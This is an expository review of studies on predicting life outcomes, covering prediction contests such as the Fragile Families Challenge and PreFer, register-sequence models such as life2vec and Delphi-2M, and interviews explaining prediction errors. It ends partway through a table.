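All the teams in a prediction contest have the same data, so the contest can't show whether other data would have allowed better predictions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, for example, the organisers removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy. Where a family lives probably affects its risk of eviction, but no team could use location in its predictions.

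### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of this contest. The data came from a survey of children born in large US cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Interviewers collected information at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children, visited homes and tested the children's vocabulary. The contest data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each.

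Teams used the data up to age nine to predict six outcomes at 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it had suffered, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or taken part in job training. The teams could see these outcomes for half of the families. The organisers used some of the other families for a public leaderboard and kept the rest for final scoring, so that teams couldn't tune their models to the test data. Between March and August 2017, 160 teams made valid submissions.

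The task was easier than real forecasting because the teams could learn from children born around the same time who had already turned 15. Anyone predicting the future of today's nine-year-olds has to learn from older children, who grew up in different years.

Even so, the best R² was only 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. It was 0.05 or 0.06 for grit, eviction and job training, and 0.03 for layoffs. The typical error is proportional to √(1 − R²), so the best model for hardship had a typical error only 12 per cent smaller than that of guessing the average for every family. For layoffs, the improvement was less than 2 per cent.

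The organisers also tested a baseline that used only four variables, which an expert on families chose. Three described the mother when the child was born: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was the outcome at age nine, or a closely related measure, such as earlier hardship. The best submissions, some of which used thousands of variables, were only slightly more accurate than this baseline, and many submissions were worse.

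Salganik and colleagues found that the submissions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and that errors depended far more on the family than on the method. All the teams did badly on children with unusually high or low grades, and on families that had been evicted. Any set of weak models would produce this pattern. A model that can explain little of the variation makes predictions close to the average, so weak models make similar predictions and miss everyone who is far from the average. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that some families are inherently unpredictable.

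Combining the submissions did not improve accuracy much, which is more telling. If some teams had found useful patterns that others had missed, a combination should have been clearly more accurate than any single submission. The teams had probably found much the same patterns, so it is less likely that using the same methods better would have raised the scores substantially.

The contest is less informative about which methods are best. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the winner for predicting grades changed more than half the time when the organisers repeatedly redrew the test families at random.

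### Hundreds of outcomes from the same families

Six outcomes are too few to show whether such low scores are typical, so Cantrell and colleagues used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. They started from more than 1,600 variables and excluded those they couldn't sensibly compare, such as questions that interviewers asked only some families. They also left out two questions about whether the teenager had ever been attracted to a girl or a boy, because models that predict sexual orientation could harm people.

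For each outcome, their program tried up to 340 combinations of methods for preparing the data, selecting 1 to 50 of the more than 15,000 available features, and fitting a model, which could be anything from a simple regression to a neural network. By varying the settings for each combination, it trained up to 15,160 models per outcome.

When researchers try so many models, some will score well by luck. If 15,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, about 15 will get all ten right, but they will do no better than anyone else on the next ten. Cantrell and colleagues therefore chose the best model using one set of families and measured its R² on another. They did this five times, setting aside different families each time, so every family contributed to the final score.

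The median R² of 0.03 means that the typical error was only 1.5 per cent smaller than the error from guessing the average. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen models did no better than that guess. For the five outcomes in both studies, the scores were similar to those of the contest's winners, so using a standard procedure for hundreds of outcomes probably does not explain the low scores.

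Some outcomes were much more predictable. The table compares the R² of the full procedure with that of a baseline model that used only the earlier survey item most closely related to the outcome.

| Outcome at age 15 | Full procedure | One earlier item |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
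| Weight | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Caregiver's other biological children in the household | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Doctor has diagnosed the child with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Eight of the ten most predictable outcomes are physical characteristics, mostly different measures of height and weight, and the other two are marriage and household income. Many of the outcomes in the table change slowly, and some can hardly be reversed. For example, a caregiver who had smoked regularly by the time the child was nine still counts as having "ever smoked" six years later. A high R² for such an outcome mostly reflects what was already true at the earlier interview, and is little evidence of how well anyone can predict what people will do next.

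The full procedure added little to the baseline. Its median skill was 0.01 across all outcomes and 0.06 among the tenth with the highest R². Skill was negative for 31 per cent of outcomes, although the program could choose the baseline as its model. With so few families, the model that did best in the selection stage often wasn't the best for the families set aside.

Height was one of the few outcomes with both a high R² and a high skill, but the skill was high only because the original baseline was limited to one item, the child's sex. The complex procedure did better because it could combine sex with height at age nine, both obvious predictors. For teenagers' own reports of their height, a simple model with those two predictors reached an R² of 0.58, close to the full procedure's 0.61.

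Something similar may explain the high skill in predicting the number of other children in the household. Older siblings leave home, so a prediction needs their ages as well as their number. High skill can therefore come from comparison with too simple a baseline, rather than from a complex pattern in people's lives.

Cantrell and colleagues also found that parents were more predictable than their children. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes that concerned only a parent, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. One possible reason is that the survey had asked parents many of the same questions before, but had not asked the children about topics such as dating when they were nine. However, parents remained more predictable both among outcomes that the survey had measured earlier and among those it had not. Adults' lives may be more settled, though other differences between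 the two groups of questions could also explain the gap.

These results are provisional. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the sample, 2,121 families, and each model learned from at most 80 per cent of those. They plan to repeat the analysis on the other half, and then on all the families if the results agree. They didn't test tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, which learn from many tables of data in advance and can then make predictions from a small new one. Pretrained models have forecast bike and taxi demand well, so they might help here too, especially with so few families to learn from.

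### A contest to predict births

The Dutch contest PreFer, described in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), tested a single outcome with much better data. Participants had to use information up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child, including by adoption, between 2021 and 2023.

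The contest had two parts. In one, 147 researchers in 41 teams used a long-running survey with more than 30,000 variables, including health, personality and relationships. They could train their models on 987 people whose outcomes were known, and the organisers tested the models on another 395. In the other part, 12 teams used register data on the whole population, including income, jobs, addresses and family ties. They could train their models on about four million people, and the final test covered more than a million others.

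The table compares the best model from each part with simple baselines. The demographic baseline used age, sex, education, partnership status, whether the person already had children, and the age of the youngest child. The intentions baseline used only people's answers about whether they expected to have more children and how soon.

| | F1 | Share of new parents found | Share of predicted births that happened | R² |
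|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: best model | 0.76 | 66% | 91% | 0.53 |
| Survey: intentions | 0.64 | 55% | 76% | 0.38 |
| Survey: demographic | 0.25 | 18% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Registers: best model | 0.59 | 64% | 55% | 0.35 |
| Registers: demographic | 0.19 | 12% | 49% | 0.15 |

One team won both parts with a well-established method, collections of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The team used about 100 variables or fewer, which it chose for their likely relevance to having children. A transformer and a language model, which processed people's life histories as sequences or text, each scored 0.57 on the register data.

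F1 scores exaggerate how much the best models improved on the demographic baselines. Sivak and colleagues point out that the best scores were about three times those of the baselines, but the baselines predicted a birth only if its probability was above 50 per cent, while several teams chose the cut-off that gave them the highest F1. A rule that predicted a birth for everyone would have scored 0.26 on the registers and 0.36 on the survey, more than either demographic baseline. R² doesn't depend on a cut-off, and for the registers it rose from 0.15 to 0.35, which is a large improvement but smaller than the roughly threefold difference in F1.

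The intentions baseline is much harder to beat, and only 38 per cent of the survey models did so. When Sivak and colleagues removed all the questions about intentions from the best model, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The F1 of another model, which used all the variables from recent years, fell from 0.71 to 0.54, so thousands of other answers did not make up for the missing ones about intentions.

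Part of the value of these answers comes from pregnancies that had already begun, because the intentions variable had a separate category for people who were expecting a child. Predicting a birth for them is closer to observing it early. Most babies born in about the first nine months of 2021, a quarter of the period, were conceived by the end of 2020. The registers given to the teams contained no medical records, but the best register model was also most successful at identifying people who became parents in the first months, and its success declined quickly after that. One possible reason is that a couple who are about to have a baby may already have married or moved to a larger home.

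### Comparing the survey with the registers

The survey score of 0.76 and the register score of 0.59 are not directly comparable, because F1 depends on the base rate, which was 22 per cent in the survey data and 15 per cent in the registers. The survey's base rate was higher because some people dropped out. The researchers knew the outcome for anyone who had a baby in 2021 and then left, but they had to exclude people who left without having had a baby, because those people might have had one later.

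Sivak and colleagues used the registers to fill in missing outcomes, which gave them 1,688 people to train on, 15 per cent of whom had a new child. The best survey model, retrained on these people, had an F1 score of 0.68 on the original test group. They then randomly removed new parents from the test group until new parents made up 15 per cent of it too, and the score fell to 0.63. Most of the survey's apparent advantage therefore came from the difference in base rates. The remaining difference in F1 could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.63 score runs from 0.56 to 0.69.

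A better comparison tests both models on the same people. On the survey's test group, the average squared error was 0.09 for the survey model and 0.12 for the register model, compared with about 0.17 for guessing the average. The survey model was more accurate, although it may have benefited from learning from members of the same survey panel. The register model used four million people's records, but these did not make up for the missing information about their plans.

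The register data's score could have been too high because Statistics Netherlands identifies some unmarried couples by the fact that they have a child together. It compiled the 2020 household records in April 2021, so a few records may have revealed births that the teams were supposed to predict. At most 4 per cent of the new parents in the test were affected, and without them the best score fell only from 0.59 to 0.58. A weaker model's score fell from 0.50 to 0.36, but that may be partly because couples who live together are easier to predict.

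### Whether more people would help

To test whether more data would improve the predictions, Sivak and colleagues retrained the best models on samples of different sizes. The register model scored 0.50 when trained on about as many people as the survey had, and 0.59 when trained on the full four million, more than 2,000 times as many. Most of this improvement came with the first 100,000 people, and the score barely rose after that. The survey model improved little beyond about 1,000 people, though it could be trained on at most 1,688.

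These curves apply only to the two winning models and the variables they used. A more flexible model, or one with thousands of useful variables, might keep improving for longer. But for models like these, one well-chosen question can improve predictions as much as a huge increase in sample size. Removing the questions about intentions lowered the survey model's score by 0.11, slightly more than the register model gained from millions of additional people.

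Sivak and colleagues also gave the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra variable, which raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. Only the register model trained on the full population helped, not those trained on 50,000 or 500,000 people. This seems to conflict with the flat learning curve, but the test group contained only about 88 new parents, so a difference of 0.05 depends on a handful of people and may be due to chance.

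Combining the models in other ways, by averaging their predictions, training a new model on those predictions or pooling the variables of several teams, gave no improvement. The five best register models all missed the same 21 per cent of new parents. As in the Fragile Families Challenge, better use of the same information seems unlikely to help much. But in Sivak and colleagues' simulation of chance in conception and pregnancy, the highest possible score was well above the best scores achieved, so better information might help.

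### Objections to the Fragile Families results

Critics have offered explanations other than chance for the low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge: too few families, poor measurements, a six-year gap in the data, and an unusual group of people. Cantrell and colleagues used the same survey, so they can't settle whether most of these explanations are right. Studies of other populations can settle some of them.

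Small samples do not fully explain low predictability. Births remained only moderately predictable even with data on four million people. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026), Breen and Seltzer used 1940 US census records to predict the age at death of 121,000 men born in 1910. The records gave each man's education, income, occupation, race and marital status at about age 30. The R² was 0.013, and most predictions fell between 76 and 82, although the men died at ages from 64 to 95.

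Breen and Seltzer argue that little of this error comes from having too few people to learn from, which seems right for such a large sample and so few variables. The rest is not necessarily chance, because the census did not record whether the men smoked or had high blood pressure, and it took place at least 34 years before they died. These results also don't show that the Fragile Families sample was large enough for its thousands of variables.

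Error in measuring the outcome can also limit prediction. If 30 per cent of the variation in the answers to a questionnaire on grit were random noise, even a model that knew each child's true level of grit could not achieve an R² above 0.70. Such noise could explain part of the low score for grit, but hardly a score of 0.06. Dutch registers record births with very little error, and births were still hard to predict, so a badly measured outcome can't be the main problem there. Errors and gaps in the data used to make predictions are more serious. The value of the questions about intentions shows how much a dataset can lack even when it covers a whole population. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed families from the Fragile Families survey to find out what the survey had missed.

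The newer studies provide less evidence about the six-year gap. A parent can lose a job, remarry or move several times between a child's ninth and fifteenth birthdays, and the teams had no data on these changes. In the Dutch contest, the data ran almost to the start of the three-year period. The best R² values of 0.35 and 0.53 are higher than any in the Fragile Families Challenge, and the model was best at finding people who had children early in that period. Both facts suggest that the gap matters, but the contests also differed in country, outcome and variables, and neither study varied the gap alone. Cantrell and colleagues note that social services often use predictions for the next few weeks or months, which may well be more accurate than those in their study.

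Predictability was also low in groups unlike the families in the US survey, who were poorer than average and whose children were in adolescence, an unsettled time of life. The Dutch contest covered the general population, and Breen and Seltzer's sample was broadly representative of American men born in 1910. Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of predicting individual-level longevity*, studied older Americans using more than 150 variables and 12 types of model. Breen and Seltzer report that accuracy was low in that study too, and that age was by far the most useful variable.

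But the objection is partly right, because some groups are harder to predict than others. Breen and Seltzer's models explained less of the variation in lifespan among Black men and men with little education or income. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite research on Americans in their forties in which models predicted hourly wages with an R² of 0.53 but predicted total income and employment poorly. Models of household income reached the same R² in the Fragile Families data, so the outcome can matter more than the population.

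Groups can also differ greatly on average even when predictions for individuals are poor. In Breen and Seltzer's data, men with a college degree lived almost three years longer on average than those with only an elementary education, but many graduates died before 70 and many of the least educated lived past 90. This helps explain how researchers could use the Fragile Families survey in more than 750 journal articles by 2020 when no one could predict the families' lives accurately, a puzzle that Salganik and colleagues raise. Those articles can be right about how poverty or divorce affects children on average. But an agency deciding which family needs help has to know how accurate its predictions are for individual families, and whether a model with four variables would be just as accurate.

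## Models trained on sequences of life events in national registers

Most of the models in these contests learned from a table with one row per person and one column per variable. Life histories are hard to fit into such a table because people move house, change jobs and fall ill different numbers of times and in different orders. Some researchers have therefore applied the methods behind chatbots, which learn from sequences of words, to sequences of life events.

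The best-known of these models is life2vec, which Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained on the records of more than two million Danes and describe in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*. They contrast their results with the low scores of the Fragile Families Challenge, and argue that accurate predictions about individuals are possible if the data are detailed enough.

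### From register entries to predictions

Denmark's registers record every taxable income a resident receives, such as a salary, a pension or a student grant, along with details such as the person's job, industry and municipality. They also record hospital visits and diagnoses. Savcisens and colleagues turned each entry from 2008 to 2015 into a few tokens, or artificial words, from a fixed vocabulary of about 2,000. The vocabulary has one token for each of 100 income levels, for example, and one for each of 704 types of diagnosis.

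In one illustration, an entry for 20 May 2008 becomes four tokens: banking, the town of Køge, an income level, and manager. The entry is dated by the person's age, 28, and by the number of days since 1 January 2008, 140. A person's entries, in date order, form a sequence of up to 2,560 tokens, which starts with their sex, month and year of birth, and Danish or foreign origin.

life2vec is a transformer, a type of neural network that takes account of how each item in a sequence relates to the others. In the first stage of training, it had no outcome to predict. The researchers picked 30 per cent of the tokens in each sequence, hid most of them, and trained the model to fill them in from the events before and after. If the missing token is a job, the person's industry, income and later jobs are all clues. The researchers also swapped events in some sequences, and the model had to detect the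 change.

This exercise teaches the model which tokens occur in similar circumstances. The model arranged the 100 income levels in the right order without being given their meanings.

In the second stage, the researchers replaced the part of the network that fills in tokens with one that predicts a specific outcome, and continued training on people whose outcomes they knew. The network condenses each life into 280 numbers that help predict that outcome, so the same person has one summary for predicting death and another for predicting personality.

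### The test on early death

The main test was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years from 1 January 2016. Savcisens and colleagues left out older people, who have a high death rate, and younger people, who very rarely die. About 2.3 million residents met the criteria, which included at least 12 income records in 2015. The researchers set aside 15 per cent of people for testing and scored the models on 100,000 of them, a sample described as "semi-random" in the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*.

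As in the Fragile Families Challenge, the model learned from other people's outcomes over the same period, which made the task easier than real forecasting.

The researchers' main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here the prediction and the outcome:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of death, and TN and FN are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of survival. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the outcome score 0. The researchers used a version corrected for people who emigrated or disappeared, because they did not know whether those people had died.

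| Model | Information used | Corrected Matthews correlation | Balanced accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | full sequence | 0.413 | 78.8% | 0.845 |
| Recurrent neural network | full sequence | 0.369 | 77.8% | 0.834 |
| Simple neural network | counts of each token | 0.340 | 76.8% | 0.822 |
| Logistic regression | counts of each token | 0.149 | 63.9% | 0.735 |
| Life table | age and sex | 0.059 | 55.5% | 0.650 |

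Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths that the model predicted and the share of survivals that it predicted. The ranking score is roughly the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random person who died than to a random person who survived.

life2vec came first on all three measures, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Its Matthews correlation was about 11 per cent higher than that of the recurrent network, the improvement that Savcisens and colleagues report. In balanced accuracy and ranking, the difference was only about one percentage point. The Matthews correlation depends on where the researchers set the cut-off between "die" and "survive". They used a score of 0.5 for every model, which may have suited some models better than others.

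life2vec did best on people with many health records, and it found a larger share of the deaths in 2016 than of those in later years. Savcisens and colleagues also looked at the people whom the model considered safest. The five deaths in or nearest to that group were two accidents, a brain tumour, a cervical cancer and a heart attack. Job and hospital records may contain no warning of such deaths.

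### The 78 per cent figure

The supplement gives life2vec's balanced accuracy at predicting death as 78.8 per cent. News reports widely described the model as 78 per cent accurate, and Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* gave this as its accuracy "in the research population". After these reports, the researchers' own group, the Social Complexity Lab (2023), explained that the figure applies to a sample with equal numbers of deaths and survivals. More than 95 per cent of people in this age group survived, so always predicting "survive" would have been right more often than 78 per cent of the time.

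The other scores in the supplement can be used to estimate the error rates behind the 78.8 per cent. Suppose that 7.6 per cent of the 100,000 people in the test sample died, and that life2vec predicted 70 per cent of these deaths but also predicted death for 12 per cent of the survivors. These rates reproduce its balanced accuracy, its Matthews correlation and its F1 score of 0.44. The table applies the 70 and 12 per cent rates to three groups of 100,000 people. The 2 per cent in the last column is assumed, but is realistic for these ages.

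| | Balanced sample (50% die) | Test sample (7.6% die) | Whole population (2% die) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 50,000 | 7,600 | 2,000 |
| Deaths correctly predicted | 35,000 | 5,320 | 1,400 |
| Survivors predicted to die | 6,000 | 11,088 | 11,760 |
| Share of predicted deaths that occur | 85% | 32% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "survive" | 50% | 92% | 98% |

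The model performs equally well in all three columns, but the share of its death predictions that are correct depends on how common death is in the sample. In the balanced sample, most people whom the model predicts to die do die. In the whole population, about nine out of ten such people survive, because the model wrongly predicts death for 12 per cent of the 98,000 survivors (11,760 people) and correctly predicts it for 70 per cent of the 2,000 people who die (1,400 people).

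Scientific American also reported that life2vec did much better than guessing that everyone survives. That is true when performance is measured by the Matthews correlation or balanced accuracy, but guessing that everyone survives has higher plain accuracy in both the test sample and the population.

### Personality and emigration

Savcisens and colleagues also tested whether life2vec could predict answers to a personality questionnaire. About 9,800 Danes had rated their agreement with ten statements about extraversion, such as "On most days, I feel cheerful and optimistic", on a scale from 1 to 5. The test group was 1,417 people. The researchers scored the predictions with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

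None of the average scores exceeded 0.25. life2vec was significantly better than the recurrent network on four of the ten statements. The recurrent network did better than chance on a statement about making friends in a new place, but life2vec did not. The records therefore contain some information about personality, but far too little to describe an individual's character.

The base-rate problem is even clearer in predictions of emigration. Scientific American reported an accuracy of about 73 per cent, which is again the balanced accuracy, but the F1 score was 0.13. By the same kind of estimate as for deaths, about 7 per cent of the people whom life2vec predicted would leave Denmark did so.

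### Lives written as text

life2vec uses an artificial language, so it has to learn from the registers alone what a nurse or a broken wrist is. A language model that has read ordinary text already knows. Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *The Book of Life approach*, therefore wrote a program that turns register entries into plain English, with one "book of life" for each person.

In one example, a man called James lives with his parents in Amsterdam until June 2019, then alone in Leeuwarden, and from December in Amsterdam again with Lisa, who has always lived there. This story is easy to understand. To put it in one row of a table, a researcher would have to decide how many addresses to allow for, how to record each change of household, and where to put Lisa's own history, and would lose information with each decision.

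Verhagen and colleagues used a program to turn register data on 4 million Dutch residents into more than 100 million "books", each about three pages long. There are many books per person because the program can select different facts. The researchers acknowledge that registers omit illegal behaviour and people's own views of their lives, and that there was little evidence yet of how well the approach works.

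Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, tested it by training an existing language model further on such books. Their model, Cruijff, predicted who would have a child, the task of the Dutch contest, more accurately than a simple demographic benchmark. Its predictions improved when the researchers added those of a tree-based model to the text of each book. The tree-based model had therefore captured information from the tables that Cruijff had missed in the text, but this does not show that the combination was more accurate than the tree-based model alone.

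*Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (Stark et al., 2025) took a similar approach to predicting who will move house. In Princeton University's *The Book of Life*, Matthew Salganik, one of the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge, describes a much more ambitious long-term goal, a model that would use a person's entire health and social history to predict what happens to them next.

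### Jobs and other life events

Economists have used similar models to predict careers. *LABOR-LLM* (Athey, Brunborg and colleagues, 2024) compares two models that predict which of 335 occupations a worker will have at the next survey. The earlier one, CAREER, is a transformer trained first on 23 million American CVs and then on government surveys, which represent the population better. It predicted occupations better than previous models, many of which used only the worker's last job and a few summaries such as years of experience.

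LABOR-LLM rewrites each career in the surveys as a text resembling a CV and trains Llama-2, a language model from Meta, on these texts. The resulting model was more accurate than CAREER, even though CAREER was designed for this task. The predictions became much worse when Athey and colleagues replaced the job titles with numbers, so Llama-2 had evidently learned something useful about jobs from ordinary text. The model reached its best accuracy only with at least ten earlier entries from a person's career.

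Some of the accuracy of any model that predicts occupation comes from people who do not change jobs, because staying in the same occupation counts as an outcome, just as staying at home does in next-interval prediction. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) reports a similar effect for a model trained on administrative data. The model predicted the next entry in a person's record better when given more of their past, up to ten years, and the paper attributes this partly to people staying in the same industry.

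*LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that uses German survey data to predict a person's next life event of any kind, such as a new job or an illness. It correctly predicted both the event and the person's age at the time in 35 per cent of cases, more than twice as often as the next-best model. When it predicted the right event, its timing was off by 1.15 years on average. All the models did worse for people between 20 and 30, an age when many events happen close together.

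### Diagnoses

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, a model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases and death. It was trained on the medical histories, sex, weight, smoking and drinking of about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. The model estimates the rate at which a person is likely to develop each disease. It can also simulate the rest of someone's medical history by drawing events at random according to these rates.

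The researchers used the AUC to measure how well the model ranked people by risk. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to someone who develops a disease than to someone who does not, so 0.5 is chance. They compared people of the same sex and similar age, so that the model could not score well just by predicting more illness in older people. The average AUC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead.

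Delphi-2M ranked people by their risk of heart disease and dementia about as well as established clinical scores did. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood test of average blood sugar over recent months. As with the Dutch question about plans to have children, one direct measurement predicted the outcome better than a long record of other events.

In another test, Shmatko and colleagues gave the model the medical histories of about 63,000 people up to the age of 60 and had it simulate their later lives. In the first year, 17 per cent of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for simulations from age and sex alone. After 20 years, most of this advantage had gone, with less than 14 per cent correct. Yet across the whole group, the simulated rates of each disease at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the actual rates.

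The table compares the models described so far.

| Model | Target | Horizon | Baseline | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | death at ages 35 to 65 | 4 years | recurrent neural network | Matthews correlation of 0.41 instead of 0.37 |
| Cruijff | new child | 3 years | demographic benchmark | more accurate |
| CAREER | occupation | next survey | earlier career models | more accurate |
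| LABOR-LLM | occupation | next survey | CAREER | more accurate |
| LifeSentence | next life event and its timing | until the next event | next-best model | right more than twice as often |
| Delphi-2M | diagnoses after age 60 | 1 to 20 years | age and sex | 17% correct instead of 12–13% at first, under 14% after 20 years |

### Whether richer sequences raise the limit

More detailed records can raise the limit of predictability. When Savcisens and colleagues trained life2vec only on basic labour records, without details of jobs and employers, its Matthews correlation was 0.28, rising to 0.32 with those details and to 0.41 when diagnoses were also included. These additions improved the score more than replacing the recurrent network with a transformer did.

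Reformatting the same records cannot raise the limit on prediction accuracy, although it may help a model get closer to that limit. The limit is higher for a sequence than for a table only if the table leaves out useful information, such as the order of events. Order does not seem to have mattered much in the test on early death. The simple neural network, which only counted tokens, ranked about 82 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 85 per cent for life2vec.

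Savcisens and colleagues did not compare life2vec with an ensemble of decision trees, which is often the strongest method for data in tables. In the Dutch contest, Sivak and colleagues found that a version of life2vec and a language model both scored slightly below the best tree ensemble. The contest involved predicting births rather than deaths, and its registers contained no medical records, in which the order of events may matter more. But this is the most direct comparison available on register data, and it does not support the idea that sequences contain much useful information that a well-chosen table lacks.

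Sequence models have a clearer advantage in predicting both what will happen and when. LifeSentence scored 0.46 at predicting the next three events, only slightly above the 0.44 of a tree ensemble. When the timing also had to be right, LifeSentence scored 0.20 and the tree ensemble 0.08. Tree ensembles normally predict one outcome at a time, so some of this gap may arise because the task does not suit them.

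It is also doubtful whether life2vec shows individual lives to be more predictable than the Fragile Families Challenge suggested. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one variable that another can account for. life2vec's correlation of 0.41 gives a share of 0.17, while the best entries in the challenge had an R² of 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for material hardship. In a population where 2 per cent die, the error rates estimated above would give life2vec a correlation of only 0.24, or 0.06 when squared. The comparison is rough, because life2vec's underlying risk scores probably contain more information than its yes-or-no predictions, and death is a very different outcome from grades.

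### Ranking people by risk

A model can rank people well by risk and still be unable to predict what will happen to any one of them. In the population of 100,000 where 2 per cent die, the model predicts that 13,160 people will die, and 1,400 of them (11 per cent) do. Among the other 86,840, 600 die (0.7 per cent). The people predicted to die are about 15 times as likely to die as the rest, which is a large difference by medical standards, but 89 per cent of them survive.

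The label "predicted to die" is misleading because Savcisens and colleagues trained the model on roughly equal numbers of people who died and people who survived. If a model learns the risks in such a sample correctly, a score of 0.5 corresponds to the average risk in the real population, so everyone with an above-average risk is labelled "predicted to die". The statistician Michael Ludkovski told Scientific American that actuaries avoid this problem by estimating each person's risk of death instead of predicting whether that person will die.

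Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M's risk estimates were well calibrated. In each five-year age group, the number of people who developed a disease was close to the number the model predicted. The estimates distinguished between people better for some diseases than for others. For asthma, they were usually close to the average for a person's age and sex. They varied much more for septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, so the model could identify people at unusually high risk.

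Estimates of risk are enough for many purposes. A health service that offered check-ups to the 13 per cent of people with the highest scores would reach 70 per cent of those who would die within four years, though it could not save all of them. The Social Complexity Lab argues that nobody should use life2vec for insurance, which depends on people sharing risks that they cannot foresee. An insurer could undermine that arrangement using risk scores alone, by charging the high-risk group 15 times as much for life cover even though most of them would survive.

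## Why lives are hard to predict: interviews and simulated chance

Prediction contests and register models show how large the errors are, but not what causes them. To look for causes, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed families from the Fragile Families survey, including many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted. Sivak and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much of the error in predicting births could come from chance in conception and pregnancy.

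### Choosing whom to interview

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) used the results of the Fragile Families Challenge to choose families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. The outcome was the child's self-reported average grade at age 15 in English, history, maths and science, on a scale from 1 to 4. They considered only children whose grades were not in the winning model's training data, because a model's errors on its training data understate its errors on new data.

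In each of three cities, they sorted the children into three equal groups by predicted grade. From each group they took the child who had most exceeded the prediction and the child who had fallen furthest below it. They then drew three more at random, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the remaining range of errors. Of the 45 families selected, seven did not take part and the team replaced two, which left 40. Three of the five missing children had done worse than predicted, so the interviews slightly under-represent such cases.

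A team of 16 researchers held 114 interviews with 39 young people and 34 parents or other caregivers. They focused on the years between ages nine and 15, which the contest data did not cover. They made a timeline of homes and schools with each young person, and asked about a typical school day, the best and worst times at school, and any adults who had made a difference.

The interviewers worked in pairs. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted grade or the survey answers from age 15. The second interviewer knew both and could ask further questions at the end. A lead interviewer who knew that a child had done badly might have kept asking until some misfortune came up that seemed to explain it.

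### What the data had missed

Bella's parents had both finished high school, married soon after her birth and had steady jobs. After the survey's visit when Bella was nine, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out.

Charles's problem was much smaller. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. But in the term for which the survey recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. He reported an average of 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then stopped letting him work in the basement and his grades recovered, so the same prediction might have been quite accurate a year later.

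No survey at age nine could have recorded these events, because they had not happened yet. The survey had also missed circumstances that already existed. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her enrol in a better school. Her average was 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04.

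Hennessey's relationship with her mother seems to have mattered most, and the survey did cover it. At nine, she said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview she described physical fights, and said her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. A child whose mother was merely distant could have given the same survey answer. The model predicted an average of 2.71 for Hennessey, who reported 1.25.

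Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better. A wealthy family from another state mentored one boy, and another boy's landlord built him a gym in the basement. A survey would need a great many questions to capture such things, and each would matter to only a few children.

### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg and colleagues express the division of prediction error into irreducible error and learning error as a formula. Let Y be a child's grade, X the child's recorded answers and f(X) the model's prediction. E means the average, and E[Y | X] is the true average grade of all children with the same answers. The expected squared error is then

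E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The first term on the right, the variance of grades among children with identical answers, is the irreducible error, and the second is the learning error. There is no third term because, among children with identical answers, the deviations above and below the average grade cancel out.

Suppose grades have a variance of 0.36 among children with the same answers, so they typically differ from the average by 0.6. For each child, the model predicts the average grade of the children in its training data who gave the same answers. If there are n of them, its expected learning error is 0.36/n. The table shows the effect of adding children or yes-or-no questions, assuming each question divides the children equally. The useful question divides them into halves whose average grades differ by 0.6.

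| Training data | Irreducible error | Learning error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 children | 0.360 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
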